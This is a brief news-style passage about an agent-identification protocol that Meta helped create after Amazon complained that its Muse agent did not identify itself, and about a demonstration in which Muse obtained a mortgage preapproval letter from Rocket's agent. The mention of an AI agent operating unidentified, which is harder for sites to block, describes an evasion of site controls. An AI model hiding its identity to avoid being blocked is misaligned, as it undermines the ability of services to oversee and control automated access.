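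That protocol requires agents to identify themselves. Meta helped create it within weeks of Amazon's complaint that Muse did not identify itself. In a live demonstration, Muse used the protocol to connect to an agent run by the mortgage lender Rocket and obtained a preapproval letter for a Rocket executive within moments. Identifying itself helped Muse get the letter from Rocket, but would have made Muse easier for Amazon to block.
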